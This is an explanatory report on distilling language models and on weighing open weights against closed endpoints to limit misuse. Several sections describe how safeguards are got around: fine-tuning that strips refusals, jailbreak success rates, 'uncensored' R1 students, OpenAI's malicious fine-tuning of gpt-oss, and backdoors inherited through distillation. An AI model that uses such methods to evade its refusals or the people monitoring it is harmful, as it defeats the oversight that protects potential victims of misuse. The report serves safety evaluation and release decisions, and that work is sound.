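# Keeping Distilled Language Models Behind Closed Endpoints to Limit Misuse

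## What distilled models, open weights and closed endpoints are

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token is to follow a given text. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. For practical purposes, a file of those weights is the model, because anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run it.

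Large models cost a lot to run, so developers often train a smaller, cheaper model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a bigger one (the teacher). This technique is called distillation.

The developer of a student then has to decide how others can use it. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. With a closed endpoint, the weights stay on the developer's servers, where users send prompts and get answers back. Gating means offering a model only through a closed endpoint. Developers gate models to protect revenue and to limit misuse, such as spam, fraud or help with cyberattacks. How much gating can achieve depends a good deal on how distillation works, because developers can train a student with surprisingly little from its teacher.

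### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the technique distillation and gave it the form that much later work starts from. They noticed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". An ordinary training label ("BMW") leaves this information out, so they trained the student network on all of the teacher's probabilities.

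A network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher assigns three candidate tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 they are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order is the same, but the least likely token now has more than five times its earlier share, enough to affect training.

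In each training step, teacher and student process the same text, and the training software compares their probabilities at the same raised temperature. It also checks the student's ordinary prediction, at T = 1, against the correct answer. In the notation now common, the student's loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

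Here y is the correct answer, p the teacher's distribution and q the student's, with the temperature in brackets. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all the candidates, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues wrote the teacher's part as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that the student cannot affect, so training is the same. They generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher.

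To continue the example, suppose the student's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the first token is correct. At T = 1 the student gives that token a probability of 0.67, so the cross-entropy is about 0.41. At T = 2 the student's probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with the teacher's 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the KL divergence is about 0.06. Multiplying by T² = 4 gives 0.24, and with λ = 0.5 the total loss is about 0.32. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss, and repeats the process over millions or billions of tokens. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

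The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from fading at higher temperatures. The teacher's part of the loss pushes each student logit by (q − p)/T. Raising T also flattens both distributions, which shrinks the gap q − p roughly in proportion to 1/T, so without the factor the push would fall roughly as 1/T².

In an early test of the method, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the normal way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one number in the student, its built-in bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. A student can therefore acquire an ability without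 seeing a direct example of it in its own training data. The 98.6% figure comes from an image classifier with ten possible answers, so it can't safely be applied to language models. But the result is a reason not to assume that a student lacks a dangerous skill just because the developer left out the obvious examples.

A language model does the same kind of classification at every token, but it chooses among a few hundred thousand vocabulary entries instead of ten digits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a family of open-weight models. The versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters (weights) learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, and the training loss at that stage had no term for the correct answer. The team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once without a teacher and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average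 score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

The 2015 recipe is still in use more or less unchanged. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors (hidden triggers) in distilled models, weighted the two parts of the loss equally and used a temperature of 2. The teacher had 262,208 output slots and the student's vocabulary had 262,144 entries, so the study had to cut the teacher's distribution down to the shared tokens and rescale it before comparing the two. Matching probabilities token by token requires a common vocabulary and access to the teacher's full output distribution, and that access usually requires having the teacher's weights.

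### Training on the teacher's text alone

Distillation also works without the teacher's probabilities. A developer can send the teacher prompts, save the answers and fine-tune the student on them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In the example above, a teacher running at T = 1 would write the first token about 87 times in 100, and each saved answer records one such draw. One draw holds less information than three probabilities do, but a large collection of draws makes up for much of the difference. Collecting them requires only access to an endpoint. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that a company distilling its own model can use the teacher's internal probabilities, while outsiders copying a model without permission often have only its outputs.

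Stanford's Alpaca was an early demonstration of how cheap distillation can be. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and prompted text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, to generate more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for under 500 dollars. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than 100 dollars. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The five student authors were the judges, and Alpaca generated false statements more often than text-davinci-003, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the models were equally good. It is still good evidence that building an instruction-following chatbot no longer required a large budget.

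The team put Alpaca online as a public demo, in effect a small endpoint, with a content filter, watermarked outputs and terms that barred commercial use. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that they closed it on 21 March 2023, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. The source code stayed public, so others could still build the same model. Taori and colleagues had already argued that, with the recipe published, releasing the weights as well would add little risk. They accepted that people could get around the filter and watermark by running the weights or training their own copy. Their argument is sound only if outsiders can obtain a decent base model and a teacher that answers queries.

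The more recent *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, into a student with 93 million, about one seventy-fifth the size. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked sequence and fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. The distillation took 1,827 H100 GPU-hours, or about nine and a half days on a single machine with eight H100s. Of those hours, 1,433 went to training on stored text from the teacher and 394 to training on the student's own text, using the teacher's probabilities to correct it. By comparison, training gpt-oss-120b from scratch took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), though that run produced a far more capable model.

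The student in this study is weak. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is under a stronger model (lower is better), was 19.83, against the teacher's 12.07. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, it scored 27%. Sun and colleagues also compared training methods, which is more relevant to gating. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of 300 million tokens gave a perplexity of 25.23, while ordinary training on the same text, without the probabilities, gave 20.71. Their full method, which queries the teacher repeatedly, improved on 20.71 by less than one point. At least for this kind of model, most of the benefit came from the teacher's text, which an endpoint gives to its users.

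Sun and colleagues list the risks they see in their own work. Better small models make it cheaper to produce text in bulk, including spam, misleading content and impersonation. A student may also inherit its teacher's flaws, including toxicity, social bias, unsafe instruction-following and memorised private information. They recommend putting students through the same safety checks as teachers, and they suggest access controls "when the resulting model is capable enough for misuse". Their own student is far less capable than that, and they plan to release their models, code and data. The case for gating a distilled model therefore depends on what that model can do rather than on the fact that it was distilled.

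### Closed teachers and open students

Companies often keep a strong teacher model private and publish a smaller student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image-generation model into smaller open-weight versions. The company can charge for its best model while the smaller ones build an audience.

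Llama 4 is a less clear example. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick but only previewed Behemoth, the much larger model it described as their teacher. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later compilation of Meta's technical disclosures, still lists Behemoth only as a preview. Meta's decision not to release it may have had nothing to do with fear of misuse. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

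Gemma 2's teacher may not have been closed. Google DeepMind did not name it, but the Gemma 2 report mentions distilling "from 27B to 9B", and Google DeepMind also published a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that it had trained from scratch. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes distillation as the method behind Gemma 3's pre-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls Gemma 4's pre-training similar to Gemma 3's, without naming a teacher. Gemma 4 is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

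Keeping a teacher model closed is therefore weak evidence that its owner thought it dangerous. It also doesn't contain all of the teacher's abilities, because each published student has some of them. The owner therefore needs to decide separately whether to publish each student.

### What an endpoint allows and published weights do not

The standard argument for gating comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Before it, researchers worried about misuse had mostly debated which of the paper, code and weights to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. He called this kind of controlled interaction structured access. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an interface.

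On this view, publishing only some of the information works badly because users end up with either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive outputs. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Publishers also cannot take information back if they discover a problem, and the first recipients can pass it on to anyone.

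Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Others are procedural, such as vetting customers and turning away those who intend to use the model for medical diagnosis, if the developer does not want it used that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls protect very little, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

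A provider that serves a model through an endpoint can intervene at several points. An input filter can block a prompt before it reaches the model. Prompt rewriting can add to or alter the prompt to steer the answer away from harm, and a post-generation classifier, a separate model that judges the output, can block an answer before it reaches the user. The provider can also keep records, notice an account that sends ten thousand near-identical requests for phishing emails, and close it. If someone finds a way around the filters, the provider can fix the flaw on its servers for every user at once. It can also withdraw an ability or the entire model.

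None of this applies to downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside them, but the user decides whether to switch it on. The developer receives no records from downloaded copies, can't force updates on them and can't stop them working if it changes its mind. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it said that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access after release. Businesses that build on the models may have to recreate the safeguards that OpenAI runs around its own endpoint.

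The contrast is real, but less sharp than it can seem from the argument for structured access. An endpoint's answers can serve as training data, so a closed endpoint does not fully prevent others from reproducing the model's abilities. Companies can train a student on those answers without permission (illicit distillation), and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such a student may keep the teacher's coding ability while learning little of its safety training. Gating also gives the provider a lot of power. Shevlane responds that governments or other outside bodies could make or regulate the decisions about access, which is possible, but somebody would have to build the institution to do it.

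*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing whether a component of an AI system is available is of little use without knowing who can actually use it. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money to run a model), technical usability (the skill required) and utility (how useful the model is once running). It agrees with Shevlane that a provider can monitor and rate-limit an endpoint and block its users, while a locally hosted model is hard or impossible to monitor. But it adds that an easy interface brings in people with no technical background, including malicious ones. A closed model with a chat interface may be within reach of more would-be misusers than an open model that needs a rack of servers to run. Users of a monitored endpoint also lose some privacy, and the model can change without notice.

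The resourcing axis matters most for distilled models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight H100 chips, which cost $200,000 before counting the servers. Most individuals can't afford that, even though the weights are free. Distillation removes this barrier when a developer publishes the weights of a small student model. The same researchers note that an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, runs on a personal computer. Google DeepMind reports that the largest Gemma 4 model needs about 19 gigabytes of memory in compressed form, and the smallest needs less than one.

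## Testing what a distilled model can do and which safeguards it kept

A small distilled model that runs on a personal computer creates a misuse problem only if it can do something harmful and will do it on request. So before choosing between open weights and a closed endpoint, a developer needs to test what the model can do and what it refuses. A developer who might publish the weights also needs to know how dangerous the model becomes after someone deliberately modifies it.

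Capability tests use tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice computer system. In refusal tests, researchers send the model harmful requests, both plain ones and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They report the share of requests that produce harmful output as the attack success rate, and a lower rate is safer. In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, so that it stops refusing and gets better at dangerous tasks, and then runs the capability tests again.

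*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether it kept the teacher's safety traits. It also describes earlier work in which students picked up traits of a modified teacher from training data unrelated to those traits, so reviewing the training data is no substitute for testing the student.

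### Why a student can learn the skill without the refusal

A student trained on the teacher's solutions to maths problems gets better at maths, but nothing in that training rewards it for refusing to help with fraud. The training can also weaken refusals the student already had, because the same weights produce both the maths and the refusals.

The students of DeepSeek-R1 are a well-studied example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate text (a reasoning trace) before it answers. DeepSeek also published six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them maths and code.

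R1 itself had safety training. Its last training stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score came from a separate model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The students got no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also collected their roughly 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, before the stage that used the safety score. The remaining 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. These may have included some refusals, but Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the students.

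The skills transferred well to the students. The smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek reported the students' results on five maths, science and coding benchmarks. Its paper also includes a long safety evaluation, but the tables in that evaluation compare R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model with other companies' models.

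Each student's starting point also matters. Five of the six began as base models, which had learned to predict text but had not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These five therefore had few refusals to lose in distillation. The 70-billion-parameter student had more, because it began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through that training.

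### What happened to the R1 students' refusals

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students for the telecoms company China Unicom. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark that combines multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content with risky questions that a model should refuse. On average, the students scored slightly lower than the comparison models on multiple-choice accuracy (74.0% compared with 76.2%) and refusal rate (59.4% compared with 60.7%), but they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% compared with 5.6%).

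Accuracy changed much more for individual models than on average. The 14-billion-parameter student was 9.8 points less accurate than its comparison model, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student was 7.3 points more accurate than its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama student gained from the Chinese text among the 800,000 samples, since Llama had previously been trained on little Chinese. All six students were less accurate than their comparison models on questions about discrimination.

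The China Unicom team used the Instruct version of each model as the baseline, but only the 70-billion-parameter student started from an Instruct model. The other five students were compared with related models that had different training, so those gaps don't measure the effect of distillation alone. The 70-billion-parameter pair is the cleanest case, and *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pair in English.

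| Test | Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student, 70B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiSafetyBench, multiple choice | Correct answers (higher is safer) | 87.4% | 82.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CHiSafetyBench, risky questions | Refusals (higher is safer) | 52.5% | 55.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CHiSafetyBench, risky questions | Harmful answers (lower is safer) | 6.9% | 3.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
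| AIR-Bench, requests that break laws or company policies | Safe responses (higher is safer) | 52.9% | 46.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Help with cyberattacks | Safe responses (higher is safer) | 27.1% | 22.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | Safe responses (higher is safer) | 70.4% | 43.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Simulated phishing conversations | Safe responses (higher is safer) | 4.0% | 0.0% | Zhou and colleagues |

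In Chinese, the student was worse at recognising risky content but gave half as many harmful answers. In English it did worse on every test, although the phishing result means little because Llama rarely refused even before distillation. The China Unicom team thinks the gains on refusal came from the student understanding Chinese better. If so, the English results are a better guide to how much safety training distillation removed.

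Zhou and colleagues also found that when both models answered a harmful AIR-Bench question, the student's answer tended to be more useful to the person asking. A modest rise in the number of unsafe answers can therefore come with a larger rise in potential harm.

The most striking figure comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study of 32 open-weight models. Li and colleagues reported that attack success against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation from R1. They measured this on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using an attack that adds text to each request, so the figure is not the rate at which the student complies with plain harmful requests. DeepSeek lists Llama 3.3, not 3.1, as the student's starting model. If Li and colleagues did test 3.1, some of the gap could reflect differences between the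 two Llama releases, though probably not most of it.

Under the same attack, two other students were safer than their comparison models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, a stronger version of the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 9.0% against its student counterpart. The student had no such advantage under a different kind of attack, which succeeded 36.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 37.3% against the student.

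Li and colleagues attribute the losses to how the training data is divided among goals such as safety, reasoning and following instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter students learned from the same samples. Their starting models seem a better explanation, since Qwen2.5-32B was a base model with little refusal training to lose and the Llama model had plenty. This also fits the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, which DeepSeek released with a later version of R1, because DeepSeek's model card says that it started from the base version of Qwen3 8B, not the instruction-tuned one.

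Scoring also affects the results. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer was harmful. The students write traces and the Llama model doesn't, so a student has two chances to fail. In DeepSeek's own tests on the HarmBench benchmark, without any outside filter, R1 scored 58% for safety with its trace hidden and 35% with the trace included. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak HarmBench results to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. A high attack success rate may therefore have little to do with the misuse a developer is worried about, so it's worth checking which requests succeeded.

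Chance also affects the results. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts that R1's 8-billion-parameter student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and found that the first sentence of the trace often determined whether it refused. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 (on a scale from 0 to 1) over 15 runs each. R1's 7-billion-parameter student showed a broadly similar pattern. A developer who runs each prompt only once may record a refusal for a request that the model would answer on another run.

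### Distilling refusals can backfire

An obvious remedy is to put the teacher's refusals into the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the China Unicom team, tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three students on its responses. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

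Attacks succeeded more often against all three students after distillation. The success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B-IT, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though the Llama increase was not statistically significant. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

The researchers offer three explanations. First, about a third of o1-mini's responses were "boundary" cases, which were safe but discussed a sensitive subject in some detail instead of declining. Students may learn from these to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop. Second, students may amplify the teacher's occasional failures. Third, training on a narrow task may overwrite the students' existing safety training.

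The researchers directly tested only the explanation about boundary cases. When they trained the students on simple refusals alone, attack success fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their starting rates. Gemma's rate still rose, to 12.0%. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which could account for some of the improvement. With either dataset, the students' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped four to nine points.

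Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models from larger models in the same families. They used 15,000 ordinary instruction examples and a loss that weighted the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers equally. They trained one version of each small model with the examples wrapped in its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and another version without the template. They tested both versions with the template, as real users would encounter them.

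| Student | Benchmark | Attack success before | After, with template | After, without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SorryBench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Leaving out the template preserved refusals but reduced the gains in following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's use of the template causes most of the loss in refusals. Their results for Llama and Gemma suggest that the combination matters more, since attack success stayed within 2.3 points of its starting value when only the student or only the teacher used the template, and the biggest losses occurred only when both did.

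With the template, fine-tuning the students on the same examples without a teacher weakened the safeguards of Gemma and Qwen about as much as distillation did, though it weakened Llama's less on HarmBench. A good part of the loss therefore comes from any further training of a model that already refuses harmful requests, and developers should expect it even when the teacher and the data both look safe.

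A developer who finds this problem can often repair it. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned the R1 students on around 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning examples. Average accuracy on CHiSafetyBench's multiple-choice questions rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, above the comparison models, and the rate of harmful answers halved to 1.6%. Reasoning declined only slightly, by at most 4.1 points on a coding benchmark and 3.1 on a maths one. The safety examples covered areas that the benchmark also tests, such as discrimination, so the gains on other kinds of misuse may be smaller.

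### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Repairing refusals does little against someone who downloads the weights and trains the refusals away again. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what such a person could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. It can be applied to any open-weight model, distilled or not.

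They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusals of unsafe prompts fell close to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They also trained the model to do as well as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

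OpenAI wanted to know both how dangerous the modified model was in absolute terms and its marginal risk, meaning the harm its release would add beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. To assess absolute danger, OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

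The training made a clear difference in biology. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. However, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests.

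Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The modified model's slight improvement on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On simulated computer networks, where an attacker must chain several steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. Many of the failures came from general weaknesses, as the model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Other ways of drawing out its abilities added at most four percentage points.

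Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.02, the chance of solving a task is 2% in one try and 64% in 50 tries. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the model may never solve some tasks, however many times it tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the measured results that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before then.

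OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The team did not give the rival open models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This somewhat strengthens the evidence that the marginal risk was small.

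The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because, in biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. If o3's endpoint stopped most of those attempts, an open model of similar ability would give attackers capabilities they didn't already have. The case for publishing therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models work.

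Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Each release in a series could add very little risk over the one before, yet the total could still become dangerous. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, and they expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold. The gpt-oss figures describe a 2025 model and can't be used to show that a newer one is safe.

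By November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary for open-weight release. It recommends testing more kinds of modification than OpenAI did, since OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The additional kinds include editing or removing parts of the network, merging it with other models, and distilling it again. According to the framework, existing safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

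### Which results matter for which release

For published weights, the worst-case capability test should count most, because attackers can train the refusals away. People have already done this to R1 students, and Wallace and colleagues cite publicly available "uncensored" versions of two. Refusals still have some value, because many users lack the skill or motivation to remove them. A good refusal score is evidence about those users, but a developer can infer very little from it about a determined attacker.

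Publishing a student could also expose weaknesses in a teacher that stays closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, because monitoring makes it harder to search the closed models directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues found refusal patterns in two students of R1 that suggest models with a common teacher can share weaknesses, but they did not test whether the teacher shares them too. A developer with a closed teacher should check this before publishing its student.

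If the developer serves the model through an endpoint, testing should cover the whole service, including its filters. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts when it ran alone, but only 4.3% with the company's risk-control system, which checks suspicious conversations with a second model. Testing only the weights would therefore greatly overestimate the risk of the service, though it would reveal risks in the model that a test of the service would miss almost entirely. The test should also include harmless requests, because a filter can get a low attack success rate by blocking almost everything.

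Testing a closed model's capabilities with refusals removed is still useful because it shows how much damage one successful jailbreak could do. If the endpoint lets customers fine-tune the model, they can change its behaviour without holding the weights, so the developer also needs to test hostile fine-tuning through that service.

Any capability test can suffer from under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out an ability the model has. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on biological threats because it refused to answer, and the ability appeared once the refusals were gone. Wallace and colleagues list causes that are harder to spot: small training sets, basic tools and possibly too little training on biology texts. Their cybersecurity data also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high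 one, because the testers may not have found the right method.

This is a particular concern with students like R1's. OpenAI expected only limited gains from further training because gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The R1 students had undergone none, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding it could substantially improve their performance. DeepSeek left that work to the research community, so the students' published scores may be well below what someone with the weights could achieve. Before relying on a low score for such a student, its developer should do the extra training and retest the model.

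## Deciding whether to withhold the weights

A developer who has tested a student model knows roughly what it can do and how easily someone could remove its refusals. To decide whether to publish the weights, the developer also needs to estimate how much harm publishing would add, and compare that with what users would lose if the weights stayed closed. The added harm depends on which models are already available. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little if criminals already have several others that write them equally well, but even a weaker model can add a lot if it is the first one that people can run without supervision.

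### Marginal risk

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess it. They compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search, and they recommend looking at one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps. For phishing emails written by a distilled model, the steps would go roughly like this:

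1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, to whom, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much phishing happens already.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the problem.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever it adds.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

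Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their view, none of the six is enough on its own to show that open models increase risk, though being incomplete doesn't make them wrong.

When they applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and assumes that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Cyber tests from 2026 give good reason to doubt that assumption.

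Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also needs to compare publishing them with keeping the same model behind an endpoint. Some misuse will get past the endpoint's filters, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

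They also say their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no step for weighing risks against benefits or for counting what people lose when a developer doesn't publish. A developer can do both with simple arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can express harm and benefit in the same units (all the numbers here are invented). Publishing the student would add 10 units of harm a month, and serving it through an endpoint would add 2. Withholding the weights would lose 3 units of benefit a month, mostly for people who need the weights themselves. The developer expects another company to publish a comparable model in five months, after which anyone the endpoint refuses can use that model instead.

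Over those five months, gating prevents (10 − 2) × 5 = 40 units of harm but also 3 × 5 = 15 units of benefit, so the developer should keep the weights closed.

When an equally capable open model already exists, anyone who wants to misuse the student can use that model instead, so gating prevents very little harm. If gating still loses 3 units of benefit a month, the developer should publish the weights. That loss would probably fall too, because the other model would meet some of the demand for the student's weights. It would stay near 3 only if the student offered something the other model lacked, such as a smaller size or better Swahili.

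As a general rule, gating is worthwhile when

$$(H_p - H_s - B)\,L > F$$

Here H_p is the monthly harm from publishing, H_s the monthly harm from serving, B the monthly benefit forgone, L the number of months until comparable open weights arrive, and F the one-off cost of gating, such as building the filters. The example has F = 0 and a monthly gain of 5 units, so gating has a net gain of 25 units. With F = 20 the net gain falls to 5, and if L were also three months, gating would have a net loss of 5.

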